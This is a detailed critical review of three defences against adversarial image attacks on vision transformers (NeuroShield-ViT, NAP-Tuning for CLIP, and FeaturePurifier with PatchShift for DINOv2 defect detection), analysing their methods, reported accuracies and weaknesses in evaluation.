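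In the last one or two layers the share drops steeply, where the features differ most from the clean ones. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing focus on class-specific features near the decision, and suggest that normalisation and residual connections may also play a role. The cause may be more mechanical. If the gradient comes from a class score, it is exactly zero for every patch token after the last attention step, because no later computation uses those tokens. Most neurons in layer 11 would then score zero for both clean and attacked images, and the two top sets would hardly differ. This could explain a drop in the last layer, but not in the one before it.

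The count also does not measure how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron that is important for both images drops out of the set, even if the attack has reversed its effect.

### How the defence works

NeuroShield-ViT turns this measurement into an intervention:

1. Collect a calibration set of clean images and attacked copies of them. Islam and colleagues generated 200 pairs per dataset and used a quarter of them, 50 pairs, for the main results.
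2. Run both images of each pair through the frozen model and score every neuron.
3. Take the top p% for each image, and list the neurons that appear only for the attacked copies.
4. In the chosen layers and blocks, multiply the activation of every listed neuron by a coefficient α between 0 and 0.5, then classify new images with the altered network.

The main results use p = 0.5% and α = 0.1, so a listed neuron keeps a tenth of its activation. Written as a residual correction, the method adds

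Φ(a) = −(1 − α) · m ⊙ a

where m is 1 for listed neurons and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This correction removes 90% of the listed activations whether or not anyone has attacked the image. It needs no detector and no clean reference at test time.

NeuroShield-ViT needs examples of an attack in advance. Islam and colleagues do not name the attack used to make the calibration pairs, or say whether each test used pairs from the same attack. They acknowledge that relying on a list of neurons drawn up beforehand may limit the method against new attacks, and propose finding the neurons dynamically in future work.

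The best value of α depends on p and the size of the calibration set. With the whole calibration set and p = 2%, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was 28% when the listed neurons were switched off completely (α = 0) and 74% when they kept half their activation (α = 0.5). With only 5% of the set and p = 0.5%, accuracy was higher at α = 0 (65%) than at α = 0.5 (16%). Presumably more calibration pairs and a larger p produce a longer list, which includes neurons that clean recognition also needs. With a short list, suppression has to be stronger to have any effect.

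### Accuracy under attack

The tests cover four models. DeiT is a vision transformer with nearly the same design as ViT but a different training recipe. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is PGD with a single step. Each cell gives percentage accuracy without and with NeuroShield-ViT. The last row uses Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the others use 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | IGO |
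|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 84.7 → 78.1 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 10.1 → 60.3 | 6.2 → 60.4 | 0.0 → 62.7 |
| DeiT-Base | 79.0 → 72.7 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 24.1 → 44.2 | 10.0 → 52.3 | 2.4 → 64.3 |
| ViT-Small | 81.5 → 71.0 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 11.3 → 40.7 | 1.0 → 33.0 | 0.0 → 24.0 |
| ViT-Base | 88.0 → 85.7 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 20.2 → 70.3 | 11.7 → 71.3 | 0.0 → 71.6 |
| ViT-Base, Imagenette | 85.2 → 84.5 | 53.6 → 60.0 | 23.4 → 62.2 | 15.6 → 72.3 | 0.0 → 77.8 |

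ViT-Base, the model Islam and colleagues analysed, gains the most from the defence and loses only 2.3 points of clean accuracy on the 100 classes. ViT-Small loses 10.5 points and recovers far less accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised ViT-Base's accuracy under PGD-100 from 23% to 50%. Each test used 200 images, so a figure near 70% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The FGSM gain on ImageNet is within that margin, but the gains against PGD and IGO are larger.

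The neuron list also works for other classes. When Islam and colleagues built the list from Imagenette and tested it on the 100-class set, ViT-Base kept 71.0% accuracy under IGO and 60.0% under PGD-100. The PGD-100 result is 11 points lower than with a list built from the 100-class data.

Islam and colleagues give no budget for their PGD and FGSM results, but the undefended accuracy provides a hint. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested an undefended ViT-Base under 40-step PGD. Its accuracy was 48.9% at ε = 0.001, 14.6% at 0.003, 6.0% at 0.005 and 0.9% at 0.01. Islam and colleagues' 11.7% would fit a budget of roughly 1/255, well below the 8/255 common in this field. However, their model and classes differ from Shao and colleagues', and a larger budget would give the same result if the attack's steps were too small to use it.

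IGO stops after 2,000 steps, or earlier if the embedding is close enough to the target's and the perturbed image lies within a Euclidean distance of 36 of the original. The distance is only a condition for stopping early, so IGO has no budget in the usual sense. Islam and colleagues do not give the pixel scale. A distance of 36 allows an average change of about 24/255 if pixels range from 0 to 1, which would be easy to see, but only a tenth of one brightness level if they range from 0 to 255.

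The comparison with adversarial training is also uninformative, because Islam and colleagues trained on only the 200 calibration pairs, for 20 epochs. On ImageNet, the resulting model reached 5.0% accuracy under IGO and 27.5% under PGD-100. Randomised smoothing is a more useful comparison because it needs no training examples of attacks. It reached 45.8% under IGO, so random noise alone undoes much of this attack's effect.

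### Signs that the attacks ignored the defence

Islam and colleagues describe generating perturbed images for testing, but they don't describe any attack computed with the suppression in place. Their results also suggest that the attacks didn't account for it. In the Imagenette row, the undefended model's accuracy falls with each attack from left to right, from 53.6% under FGSM to 0.0% under IGO, while the defended model's accuracy rises with each one, from 60.0% to 77.8%. Across the four models and both datasets, 100 steps of PGD always hurt the undefended model more than 20 steps did, yet in six of the eight cases the defended model scored higher against 100 steps than against 20.

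If the attacker had run PGD through the defended model, extra steps should not have weakened the attack. They could have done so if the perturbations were computed on the original weights, because a longer optimisation fits them more closely to that network and changing the network then disrupts them more. This would also explain the small gains against FGSM, since earlier research found that single-step attacks transfer to other models better than multi-step ones. Shao and colleagues chose FGSM for their own transfer tests for that reason. Islam and colleagues suggest instead that FGSM may be too simple to alter the critical neurons, or that their method may cause gradient masking.

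An attacker could include the defence in the attack. The list is the same for every image, and multiplying a linear layer's output coordinate by α has the same effect as multiplying one row of its weights and its bias by α. The defended model is therefore an ordinary vision transformer with slightly different weights, and PGD or IGO can run on it unchanged. An attacker without the list could draw up a similar one from other attacked images. Including the defence in the attack also defeated the guided denoiser.

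### Does growth in the middle layers favour early intervention?

Islam and colleagues conclude from the growth of the damage that a defence should act in the early layers, before the damage spreads, but growth alone does not imply this. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 doubles at each of five layers, reaching 32. Removing 90% of it after the first doubling leaves 0.2, which the other four layers enlarge to 3.2. Removing 90% after the last layer also leaves 3.2. As long as each layer multiplies the disturbance by a fixed factor, removing a given fraction has the same final effect at any layer.

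An early correction is better if it can remove a larger fraction of the attack's effect, or if later layers destroy image detail. But clean and attacked tokens are nearly identical in the first layers, so a learned module has less information there to tell them apart. NAP-Tuning learns a correction for every layer instead of just one.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a late effect in a related experiment that used blurred and noisy photographs instead of attacks. They fine-tuned ViT-Base on these images and applied the classifier head to the class token after every layer. The fine-tuned and original models gave the correct class similar probabilities in the early layers, but the models tuned on the strongest corruption tended to give it higher probabilities in the middle to late layers. Gao and colleagues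 suggest that the mechanism may lie there but say that confirming this needs more work. Both this improvement and the damage Islam and colleagues report could have causes in earlier layers, even though they become visible late.

The better argument for acting early comes from an experiment in which Islam and colleagues varied the layers where they suppressed neurons. Accuracy stayed near zero when they suppressed only the later layers, and rose substantially only once the range reached back to layer 3. Suppressing layer 0 alone gave high accuracy, even though that layer has the least visible damage and few adversarial neurons, and adding more layers changed little.

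That fits their account, in which the first few affected neurons start a cascade. It would also fit if the attack were tuned to the original weights, because changing layer 0 alters the input to all eleven later layers, while changing layer 10 leaves most of the computation as the attacker expected. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0, matched for activation size, would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered as well as before, the choice of neurons would not be what stops the attack. Islam and colleagues do not report such a test.

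## NAP-Tuning: a correction network before every transformer layer

NeuroShield-ViT suppresses the same neurons for every image. NAP-Tuning, by Zhang and colleagues, instead trains a small network before each of the 12 layers in CLIP's image encoder to compute corrections that depend on the image. The attacks used in training pass through these networks, whereas those used to train the guided denoiser did not pass through it. The method appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in June 2026. At an attack budget of 1/255, it is far more robust than earlier defences of its type, but there is weaker evidence that it purifies features.

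### Adversarial prompt tuning

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector with one text vector per class, made from a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose vector is most similar. This is called zero-shot classification when CLIP has had no labelled examples of the classes.

The wording of the sentence affects accuracy. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with vectors v₁, …, v_M, which a developer learns from labelled images while CLIP stays frozen. Adversarial prompt tuning, as *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) defines it, learns these vectors on attacked images:

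min over v of E[ L(x+δ, y; v) ]

An attack chooses δ for each image, as in adversarial training, but only the prompt vectors change.

*MoAPT* (2025) lists the main versions of adversarial prompt tuning. AdvPT, an earlier method by the NAP-Tuning group, and APT tune only the text prompts. FAP also tunes visual prompts, which are extra vectors placed among the image tokens, and APD adds distillation, in which a second model guides the training. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced FAP, reports that earlier visual prompts needed up to 200 extra tokens and a dataset the size of ImageNet. FAP needs only a few examples per class.

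Text prompts alone do little against a strong attack on the image. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AdvPT had the best clean accuracy of all the methods but only 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. AdvPT leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an attacker can still move the image vector almost anywhere. NAP-Tuning therefore puts prompts at every layer of both encoders and adds a correction network called a TokenRefiner.

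### One token's path through a layer

A TokenRefiner is a two-layer network g with a residual connection. For a token z it returns

z̃ = z + g(z)

so g plays the part of the correction Φ. In ViT-B/16, a patch token z that has just left layer 4 takes the following path:

1. The TokenRefiner in front of layer 5 computes g(z) and adds it to z. It treats all the other tokens the same way, one at a time.
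2. Learned prompt vectors that belong to layer 5 join the corrected tokens.
3. The frozen attention step updates z̃, drawing on the prompts as well as the other tokens.
4. The frozen MLP updates the token, which then enters the TokenRefiner in front of layer 6.

Suppose the attack has moved one coordinate of z from 0.50 to 0.90. If g(z) is −0.30 in that coordinate, layer 5 receives 0.60, and the error falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The refiner computes this correction from one token alone, so it cannot use neighbouring patches to check whether 0.90 is plausible. In later layers the token already carries some information about the rest of the image, because earlier attention steps have mixed it in, but the first refiner receives tokens that have not yet been through attention.

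The prompts can dilute what remains of the attack because their values are learned in training and do not depend on the pixels. If the prompts receive a tenth of the attention weight, the attack can disturb only the values that contribute the other nine tenths of the average, although it may also change the attention weights.

The text encoder has its own prompts and TokenRefiners, which process the words of each class name. The attack does not touch this text.

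These additions are small compared with CLIP but much larger than a set of prompts. If the hidden layer of g is as wide as a token (768 numbers), one refiner has about 1.2 million weights. Twelve refiners have 14 million, about a sixth as many as the image encoder.

### Training on clean and attacked images

Zhang and colleagues train the prompts and refiners together, with 16 labelled images per class, for 90 epochs. A five-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 generates the attacked copies, using gradients through the current model. The loss is

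L = L_clean + α(τ) · L_adv

where both terms are ordinary classification losses, one on the clean images and one on the attacked copies. The weight α depends on the epoch τ:

α(τ) = 5 / (1 + exp(−10(τ/90 − 0.5)))

The weight α starts at 0.03, reaches 2.5 halfway through and ends at 4.97. Clean images dominate until about epoch 33, when α passes 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss on attacked images has sharper curves and more local minima, so training should first find a good region using clean images. The final weight does not need careful tuning. On Oxford Flowers, a dataset of flower species, robust accuracy rose quickly as they increased the maximum weight to about 2 and gained little beyond 5, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

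### Results over eleven datasets

The tests cover ImageNet and ten smaller datasets, including sets of satellite images, aircraft, food and pets. The next table gives average percentage accuracy. PGD-100 and AutoAttack have a budget of 1/255. M-Attack is a black-box attack with a budget of 8/255. AdvPT-VLI is Zhang and colleagues' extension of AdvPT, with prompts in both encoders but no refiners.

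| Backbone and defence | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, none | 65.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |
| ViT-B/16, AdvPT | 73.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B/16, AdvPT-VLI | 51.1 | 20.5 | 16.6 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16, FAP | 68.5 | 37.8 | 16.1 | 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16, APD | 67.5 | 40.7 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| ViT-B/16, NAP-Tuning | 73.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 58.8 |
| ViT-B/32, none | 62.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 22.5 |
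| ViT-B/32, FAP | 61.1 | 35.7 | 12.7 | 38.7 |
| ViT-B/32, NAP-Tuning | 69.1 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 53.7 |

The size of NAP-Tuning's lead depends on the attack. On ViT-B/16 it is 9.2 points ahead of the next best method under PGD-100 and 32.3 points ahead under AutoAttack. (The abstract gives the AutoAttack leads as 33.5 and 33.0 points for the two backbones, but the tables give 32.3 and 31.3.) FAP loses more than half its robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while NAP-Tuning loses one point. PGD must have been a weak test here, since even undefended CLIP kept 6.0% accuracy under it.

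The small difference for NAP-Tuning suggests that its refiners do more than mask gradients, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and should have found more errors otherwise. Zhang and colleagues say that FAP and APD train against weaker attacks because they have trouble converging under stronger ones, which may explain why AutoAttack lowers their accuracy so much.

### What the labelled examples contribute

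NAP-Tuning raises clean accuracy from 65.3% to 73.5%, which is unusual for a defence. The increase comes mostly from learning the datasets, because NAP-Tuning has seen 16 labelled images of every class, while the undefended CLIP in the table classifies zero-shot. AdvPT gains just as much clean accuracy from such training without becoming robust. This gain makes it hard to see any clean accuracy lost to the defence itself.

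NAP-Tuning improves clean accuracy most on subjects where CLIP is weak. With ViT-B/16, it rises from 48.3% to 83.0% on satellite images and from 24.7% to 56.3% on aircraft. Clean accuracy often falls where CLIP is already good, dropping from 85.8% to 60.6% on food photographs and from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet. The smaller backbone does worse on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy falls from 62.0% to 48.9%. Under AutoAttack, ImageNet accuracy is 28.3% with ViT-B/16 and 20.9% with the smaller backbone.

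With one training example per class instead of 16, ViT-B/16 averages only 40.6% accuracy on clean images and 14.1% under attack. Its clean accuracy is almost 25 points below that of undefended CLIP. The refiners could leave clean features unchanged by outputting zero, as Zhang and colleagues intend, but training on so few examples does not produce this behaviour.

Robustness also depends on training with examples of the test classes. *TAME* (2026) reports zero-shot tests of several defences on ViT-B/32 over 11 datasets. NAP-Tuning averaged 14.5% under PGD and FAP averaged 23.6%, although NAP-Tuning did better in the few-shot tests. Under DI, a black-box attack, the figures were 16.0% and 27.9%. *Learning What Not to Learn* describes the same weakness in APT, which improves robustness on the classes it trained on but overfits to them. Developers using NAP-Tuning will probably need to train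 new refiners for each dataset, which makes sharing one frozen encoder less appealing.

### Do the refiners purify the features?

Zhang and colleagues say that the refiners move attacked features back towards their clean counterparts. They support this by measuring the average feature distortion under attack:

| Method | Feature distortion |
|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 8.67 |
| AdvPT | 8.63 |
| APD | 5.01 |
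| AdvPT-V (visual prompts only) | 4.87 |
| AdvPT-VLI | 4.76 |
| FAP | 3.58 |
| NAP-Tuning | 1.96 |

NAP-Tuning has the lowest value by a wide margin, but its loss does not target this. Both terms reward the correct class, and neither includes the features that the original CLIP computes for the clean image. A dog photograph's vector can end up anywhere as long as the "dog" text vector is the most similar to it, and training moves the text vectors as well. In effect, the method is adversarial training restricted to the prompts and refiners. Khan and Krawczyk, by contrast, train FeaturePurifier directly on pairs of clean and attacked features.

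The low distortion could still mean that purification emerges from training on the class labels. That depends on which clean features serve as the reference. Let f be the original encoder and F the encoder with refiners and prompts. Two distances are possible:

stability: ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖

restoration: ‖F(x+δ) − f(x)‖

The caption of the distortion table refers to a formula with the same encoder on both sides. Read literally, the formula measures stability, the distance between the defended model's features for an attacked image and its own features for the clean image. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would be perfectly stable but useless. Purification is meant to restore CLIP's original features, which matters in practice because other heads or a language model may depend on them. The fall in clean accuracy on ImageNet and food photographs shows that the defended model treats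 even unattacked images differently from CLIP.

A change of scale could also explain part of the fall in distortion. Suppose the clean feature is (6, 8) and the attacked one is (9, 4), a distance of 5. If a defence halves both vectors, the distance drops to 2.5 but the angle between them stays the same. CLIP classifies by angle, so its predictions under attack would not change. The published distances do depend on length. Undefended CLIP's distortion is 8.67, but two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the features cannot have been scaled to unit length first.

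Scale could explain the whole reduction only if NAP-Tuning's features were 4.4 times shorter than CLIP's. It cannot be the only cause, since shrinking the features would not by itself have raised accuracy under attack. Measuring the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, or the relative distance that Liao and colleagues used for the guided denoiser, would show how much of the reduction is not due to scale.

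Distortion also predicts accuracy poorly among the other methods. APD has more distortion than FAP, AdvPT-V or AdvPT-VLI, yet it is the most accurate of the four under PGD. Zhang and colleagues also present heat maps of a cat photograph. Under attack, the focus stays on the face with NAP-Tuning but drifts to the background with the other methods. The maps are consistent with their account, but they too show only how stable the models are, not whether the original features return.

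### Three ablations

The first ablation compares TokenRefiners in the image encoder, the text encoder, and both. Zhang and colleagues find that the image refiners provide most of the robustness, as expected for attacks on images. Refiners in the text encoder alone still help considerably, and using both works best. Because the text was never attacked, the text refiners have nothing to purify. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they adapt the class vectors to the purified image features. This adaptation can happen only during training, because the text encoder receives no information about the image. At test time each class has one fixed vector, so training the text refiners is much like training a more robust classifier head.

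The other two ablations include versions without refiners, and their results are hard to reconcile. In one, Zhang and colleagues vary how many layers have prompts, from 1 to 12, and train each version with and without refiners. The versions without refiners are less robust on both ImageNet and Flowers, but they still train successfully. In the other, they vary the depth of the refiner network. At depth zero, meaning no refiner, training against five-step PGD collapses and accuracy is close to random on the same two datasets. A two-layer refiner is enough to prevent this, and deeper ones add little.

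With prompts in all 12 layers, the model without refiners should be the same in both experiments. Perhaps the version that trains successfully was trained against a weaker attack, in which case the comparison changes the attack as well as the architecture. If the attack was the same, the collapse is not inevitable and may depend on the learning rate or the random starting point. Zhang and colleagues also report that accuracy on Flowers rose from 25.8% to 96.1% on clean images, and from 15.1% to 86.6% under attack. If the lower figures belong to the collapsed model, it still performs well above chance, which is about 1% for 102 classes.

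The collapse suggests that refiners make strong adversarial training possible, which is useful but different from purification. Any added network with millions of weights and a residual connection might do the same. A control like Xie and colleagues' null block would test this. It could, for instance, add the same number of weights to the attention layers through LoRA and use the same five-step attack.

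The prompts seem less important. Changing their number from 1 to 16 made little difference on ImageNet or Flowers. Using more layers helped on average, but results on ImageNet, food photographs and SUN397, a dataset of scenes, were best at an intermediate depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mild overfitting with 16 examples per class.

### Larger budgets, and the M-Attack result

The main white-box results use the same budget as training, 1/255. Work on CLIP often trains at this budget, but some of it tests further. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, trains on 16 examples per class at 1/255 and tests with AutoAttack components up to 4/255. Zhang and colleagues report larger budgets in a separate experiment, which also varies the training budget:

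| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/255 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 11.8 |

The clean accuracy of 96.1% matches that of ViT-B/16 on Flowers, the dataset where NAP-Tuning does best. On ImageNet, it keeps less than 30% accuracy at 1/255, so its accuracy has far less room to fall before reaching zero. Training at 2/255 looks like the better choice on Flowers because it more than doubles robust accuracy at 4/255, though it lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points.

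At 8/255 the default model classifies almost nothing correctly, but under M-Attack at the same budget its accuracy is 76.5% on Flowers and 58.8% on average. Accuracy is higher under M-Attack because the attack computes its gradients on other models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack to make commercial chatbots describe one picture as if it were another. At each of 300 steps, the attack crops a random part of the image, enlarges it and changes the pixels so that its embedding moves towards that of a target image. The embeddings come from three ordinary CLIP encoders, including ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. None of them contains a TokenRefiner, so the attack's gradients don't account for the correction.

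M-Attack is also less effective at 8/255 than at its default budget of 16/255. Li and colleagues report that its success rate falls from 95% to 82% against GPT-4o and from 78% to 46% against Gemini 2.0. There are also more direct ways to make a classifier fail than aiming for a particular caption. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, undefended ViT-B/16 classified 25.4% of images correctly under M-Attack and 0.0% under AutoAttack, which used an eighth of the budget.

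So the 58.8% figure applies to an attacker who has no access to the module, and the 0.1% figure to an attacker who can compute gradients through it. The collapse at 8/255 also makes it unlikely that the white-box tests failed to account for the refiners, whereas the tests of NeuroShield-ViT appear not to have accounted for its suppression.

### The comparison with TeCoA

TeCoA is an adversarial training method for CLIP that fine-tunes the image encoder's weights, using the text vectors of the class names as a guide. Zhang and colleagues compare it with NAP-Tuning on ViT-B/32 under PGD-100. TeCoA's accuracy falls from 36.8% on clean images to 21.5% under attack, while NAP-Tuning's falls from 69.1% to 44.9%. They conclude that fine-tuning the backbone damages the match between images and text that CLIP learned in pretraining, and that freezing it avoids the damage.

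That conclusion holds only if both methods had the same training data, and Zhang and colleagues do not say what TeCoA trained on here. Researchers normally train it on one large dataset and test it zero-shot on others. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that TeCoA models trained with ImageNet labels do best on ImageNet but lose much clean accuracy on 13 other datasets. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), TeCoA averaged 26.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255 over 16 datasets, nearly all of which it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 21.5% is close to this, so they may well have compared a zero-shot TeCoA model with refiners that had 16 labelled examples of every class. In the zero-shot tests in *TAME*, NAP-Tuning's average was lower than either TeCoA figure, though the settings differ.

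TeCoA may instead have been trained on the same 16 examples per class. For a small dataset, that would mean adjusting tens of millions of weights with only a few hundred images, and poor accuracy would show that full fine-tuning needs more data. The training recipe matters too. The original recipe used two-step PGD, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopts a later one with ten steps and a different optimiser because it performs better. A fairer test would take an encoder already made robust on ImageNet with TeCoA, tune prompts for it on the same 16 examples per class, and compare the result with NAP-Tuning.

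### Training time and the addition of DiffPure

Zhang and colleagues timed each method on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, using one Nvidia A800 GPU and the same number of epochs.

| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| AdvPT | 34 |
| FAP | 91 |
| APD | 95 |
| NAP-Tuning | 99 |
| TeCoA | 123 |

The refiners add only eight minutes to FAP's training time. NAP-Tuning takes about 20% less time than TeCoA, a modest saving given that it never changes the backbone. Like TeCoA, it has to send gradients through the whole encoder, because its first refiner sits before layer 1 and the attack needs gradients at the pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute TeCoA's training time to this step, but NAP-Tuning avoids only the work of computing and applying updates to the frozen weights.

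NAP-Tuning works inside the encoder, so a developer can combine it with a defence that cleans the pixels first. Zhang and colleagues put the diffusion model DiffPure in front of it and gained an average of 12.9 points over NAP-Tuning alone, with improvements on all eleven datasets. They do not describe an attack that takes the diffusion step into account. If the attacker computed the perturbations for NAP-Tuning alone, they were not designed to survive DiffPure, and the gain could be much smaller against an attack that targets both defences. The refiners add little computation, but the combination needs much more because the diffusion model must process every image in several steps before CLIP can classify it.

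## FeaturePurifier: mapping attacked DINOv2 features back to clean ones

Unlike NAP-Tuning, FeaturePurifier is trained directly to restore the original encoder's clean features. Khan and Krawczyk built it for a detector that uses DINOv2 to find defects in factory products. Under attacks that aren't designed to account for the defence, the detector regains much of its ability to locate defects. Its ability to tell defective products from normal ones recovers well on one dataset but stays not far above chance on the other two.

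### Finding defects from a few normal images

Factories have plenty of pictures of good products but few of defects, and nobody can list every possible defect in advance. Few-shot anomaly detection therefore starts from k pictures of normal products, where k is between 1 and 8 in these tests. The detector follows an earlier system called AnomalyDINO. A frozen DINOv2 model turns a picture of 448 × 448 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of patch features, each with 384 numbers. The features of the k normal pictures form a memory bank M. The anomaly score of a test patch p is its cosine distance to the nearest feature in the bank:

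d(p) = min over m in M of (1 − cos(p, m))

The patch scores form a map of likely defects. The image's score is the average of the top 1% of patch scores, about ten patches, so even a small scratch can raise it.

Suppose a detector scores each patch by the angle between its feature and the nearest bank feature, and flags any patch that scores above 0.2. A normal patch at 10° scores 0.02, and a scratch at 60° scores 0.50. An attacker can hide the scratch by turning its feature to 20°, where it scores 0.06, or make the detector flag the normal patch by turning its feature to 50°, where it scores 0.36.

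To find such perturbations with PGD, the attacker needs a gradient of the score. The nearest neighbour can change at every step, and Khan and Krawczyk consider the resulting gradient too noisy to use. They therefore train a small network, the DistanceProbe, to predict log(1 + d) from a patch feature, using 50 normal pictures that are not in the memory bank. In every category, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances is above 0.85. The attack uses a map of the true defects and maximises

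L = (mean predicted score of normal patches) − (mean predicted score of defective patches)

This loss is better suited to attacking the defect map than the image score. On a defective product, it also raises the scores of the normal patches around the defect, and the image score depends on the highest-scoring patches, wherever they are. An attacker who only wants the product to pass inspection would instead lower every patch's score. The image-level results could be worse under such an attack.

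### Training on pairs of clean and disturbed features

FeaturePurifier, written h, sits between the encoder and the nearest-neighbour search. It corrects each patch feature separately:

h(p) = p + V₂ · max(0, V₁p + c₁) + c₂

FeaturePurifier has the same form as a TokenRefiner, but only one module is used, after the last layer. With a hidden layer of 384 units, it has about 296,000 weights, a little over 1% of the encoder's 22 million. V₂ and c₂ start at zero, so the module leaves all features unchanged before training.

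Each normal picture provides five disturbed copies. Four contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The fifth comes from a ten-step PGD attack on the probe. The frozen encoder processes the original and the copies, and training pairs each disturbed patch feature p̃ with the clean feature p of the same patch. Four pictures give 4 × 5 × 1,024 = 20,480 pairs if the detector uses every patch and does not add rotated copies. The loss has two terms:

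L = average of ‖h(p̃) − p‖² + average of ‖h(p) − p‖²

The first term falls as the module restores attacked features, and the second penalises any change to clean ones. If the attack always adds 0.4 to a single coordinate, a module that always subtracts 0.4 makes the first term zero, but it also shifts clean features by 0.4, so the second term is 0.16. Subtracting 0.2 from both attacked and clean features lowers the total loss to 0.08. To lower it further, the module has to use the other coordinates to distinguish features that need correcting from those that don't.

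*Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the purifier and this loss. Its classifier learns each new class from one or five images. Dong, Wang and colleagues trained the purifier jointly with a feature extractor undergoing adversarial training, and their test attacks went through both. On miniImageNet, with one example for each of five classes, the adversarially trained baseline reached 29.1% accuracy under PGD. Each of their three additions, including the purifier, raised this by only 0.9 to 2.1 points on its own. Khan and Krawczyk attach the purifier to an encoder with no adversarial training, where it has far more to correct.

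The FeaturePurifier paper describes the defence as using only the k normal pictures, but the probe that generates the training attacks was trained on 50 more, so the defence depends on them indirectly. The main test attack also uses the same kind of probe as the training attacks, with the same attack method and budget, so its results are a poor guide to how the defence would perform against attacks built in other ways.

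### PatchShift

DINOv2 always cuts an image into the same grid of 14-pixel patches, and an attack fits its perturbation to that grid. PatchShift, the second part of the defence, breaks this alignment by moving the image relative to the grid. Khan and Krawczyk adapted the idea from earlier research on attacks confined to a small area of an image. It works as follows:

1. Make eight views of the image. The first is unshifted. For each of the others, remove a random number of rows from the top and columns from the left, up to 7 of each, and crop the rest to a whole number of patches.
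2. Run every view through the encoder, the purifier and the nearest-neighbour search to get eight defect maps.
3. Resize the maps to the original grid and take the median score at each position.
4. Smooth the result with a median filter over 3 × 3 patches.

The median limits the influence of views in which the perturbation still lines up with the grid. If a normal patch scores 0.05 in five views and 0.45 in the other three, the median is 0.05 but the mean is 0.20.

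The eight views require eight passes through the encoder. With the purifier and only one view, the detector processes 103 images per second, 1.2 times slower than without a defence.

### Results on three datasets

MVTec-AD has 15 categories of objects and materials, VisA has 12 and MPDD has six. Khan and Krawczyk measure detection with image AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores give 50%, and below that, normal images tend to score higher than defective ones. They measure localisation with per-region overlap (PRO), which reflects how much of each defective region the map covers and gives small regions the same weight as large ones. The next table shows percentages for k = 4 and a PGD-20 attack at 8/255. They computed this attack on the encoder and the probe, without the purifier or the shifts.

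| Dataset and measure | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, image AUROC | 97.5 | 97.7 | 25.8 | 76.2 |
| VisA, image AUROC | 91.2 | 89.5 | 24.9 | 61.8 |
| MPDD, image AUROC | 78.7 | 76.3 | 32.1 | 59.4 |
| MVTec-AD, PRO | 92.4 | 91.9 | 11.3 | 64.4 |
| VisA, PRO | 92.5 | 91.3 | 20.7 | 72.1 |
| MPDD, PRO | 90.5 | 84.4 | 5.9 | 59.2 |

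The gains in image AUROC look larger than they are, because the attack reverses the ranking and pushes AUROC below 50%, the level random scores would give. Returning to 50% accounts for 25 of the 37 points gained on VisA, 18 of 27 on MPDD and 24 of 50 on MVTec-AD. The localisation gains are more consistent, at 51 to 53 points on every dataset.

The averages also hide large differences between products. Under attack, the defended detector scores 99.9% image AUROC on leather but 24.1% on screws. It scores below 50% in six of the 33 categories.

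On MVTec-AD, the defended detector's image AUROC under attack rises from 65.1% with one normal picture to 82.6% with eight. Without the defence, it rises only from 20.8% to 23.5%, so a larger memory bank alone does not explain the improvement. On VisA, the defended detector improves less, from 51.6% with one picture to 62.0% with eight.

### What each part of the defence contributes

Khan and Krawczyk also tested the two parts separately under the same attack, again with k = 4:

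| Defence | MVTec-AD, image AUROC | MVTec-AD, PRO | VisA, image AUROC | VisA, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 11.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| PatchShift only | 53.7 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| FeaturePurifier only | 78.4 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| Both | 76.2 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

The purifier provides nearly all the useful gain in detection. PatchShift alone brings image AUROC only to about chance, and adding it to the purifier slightly lowers the score. Both contribute to localisation, and on VisA PatchShift alone outperforms the purifier alone.

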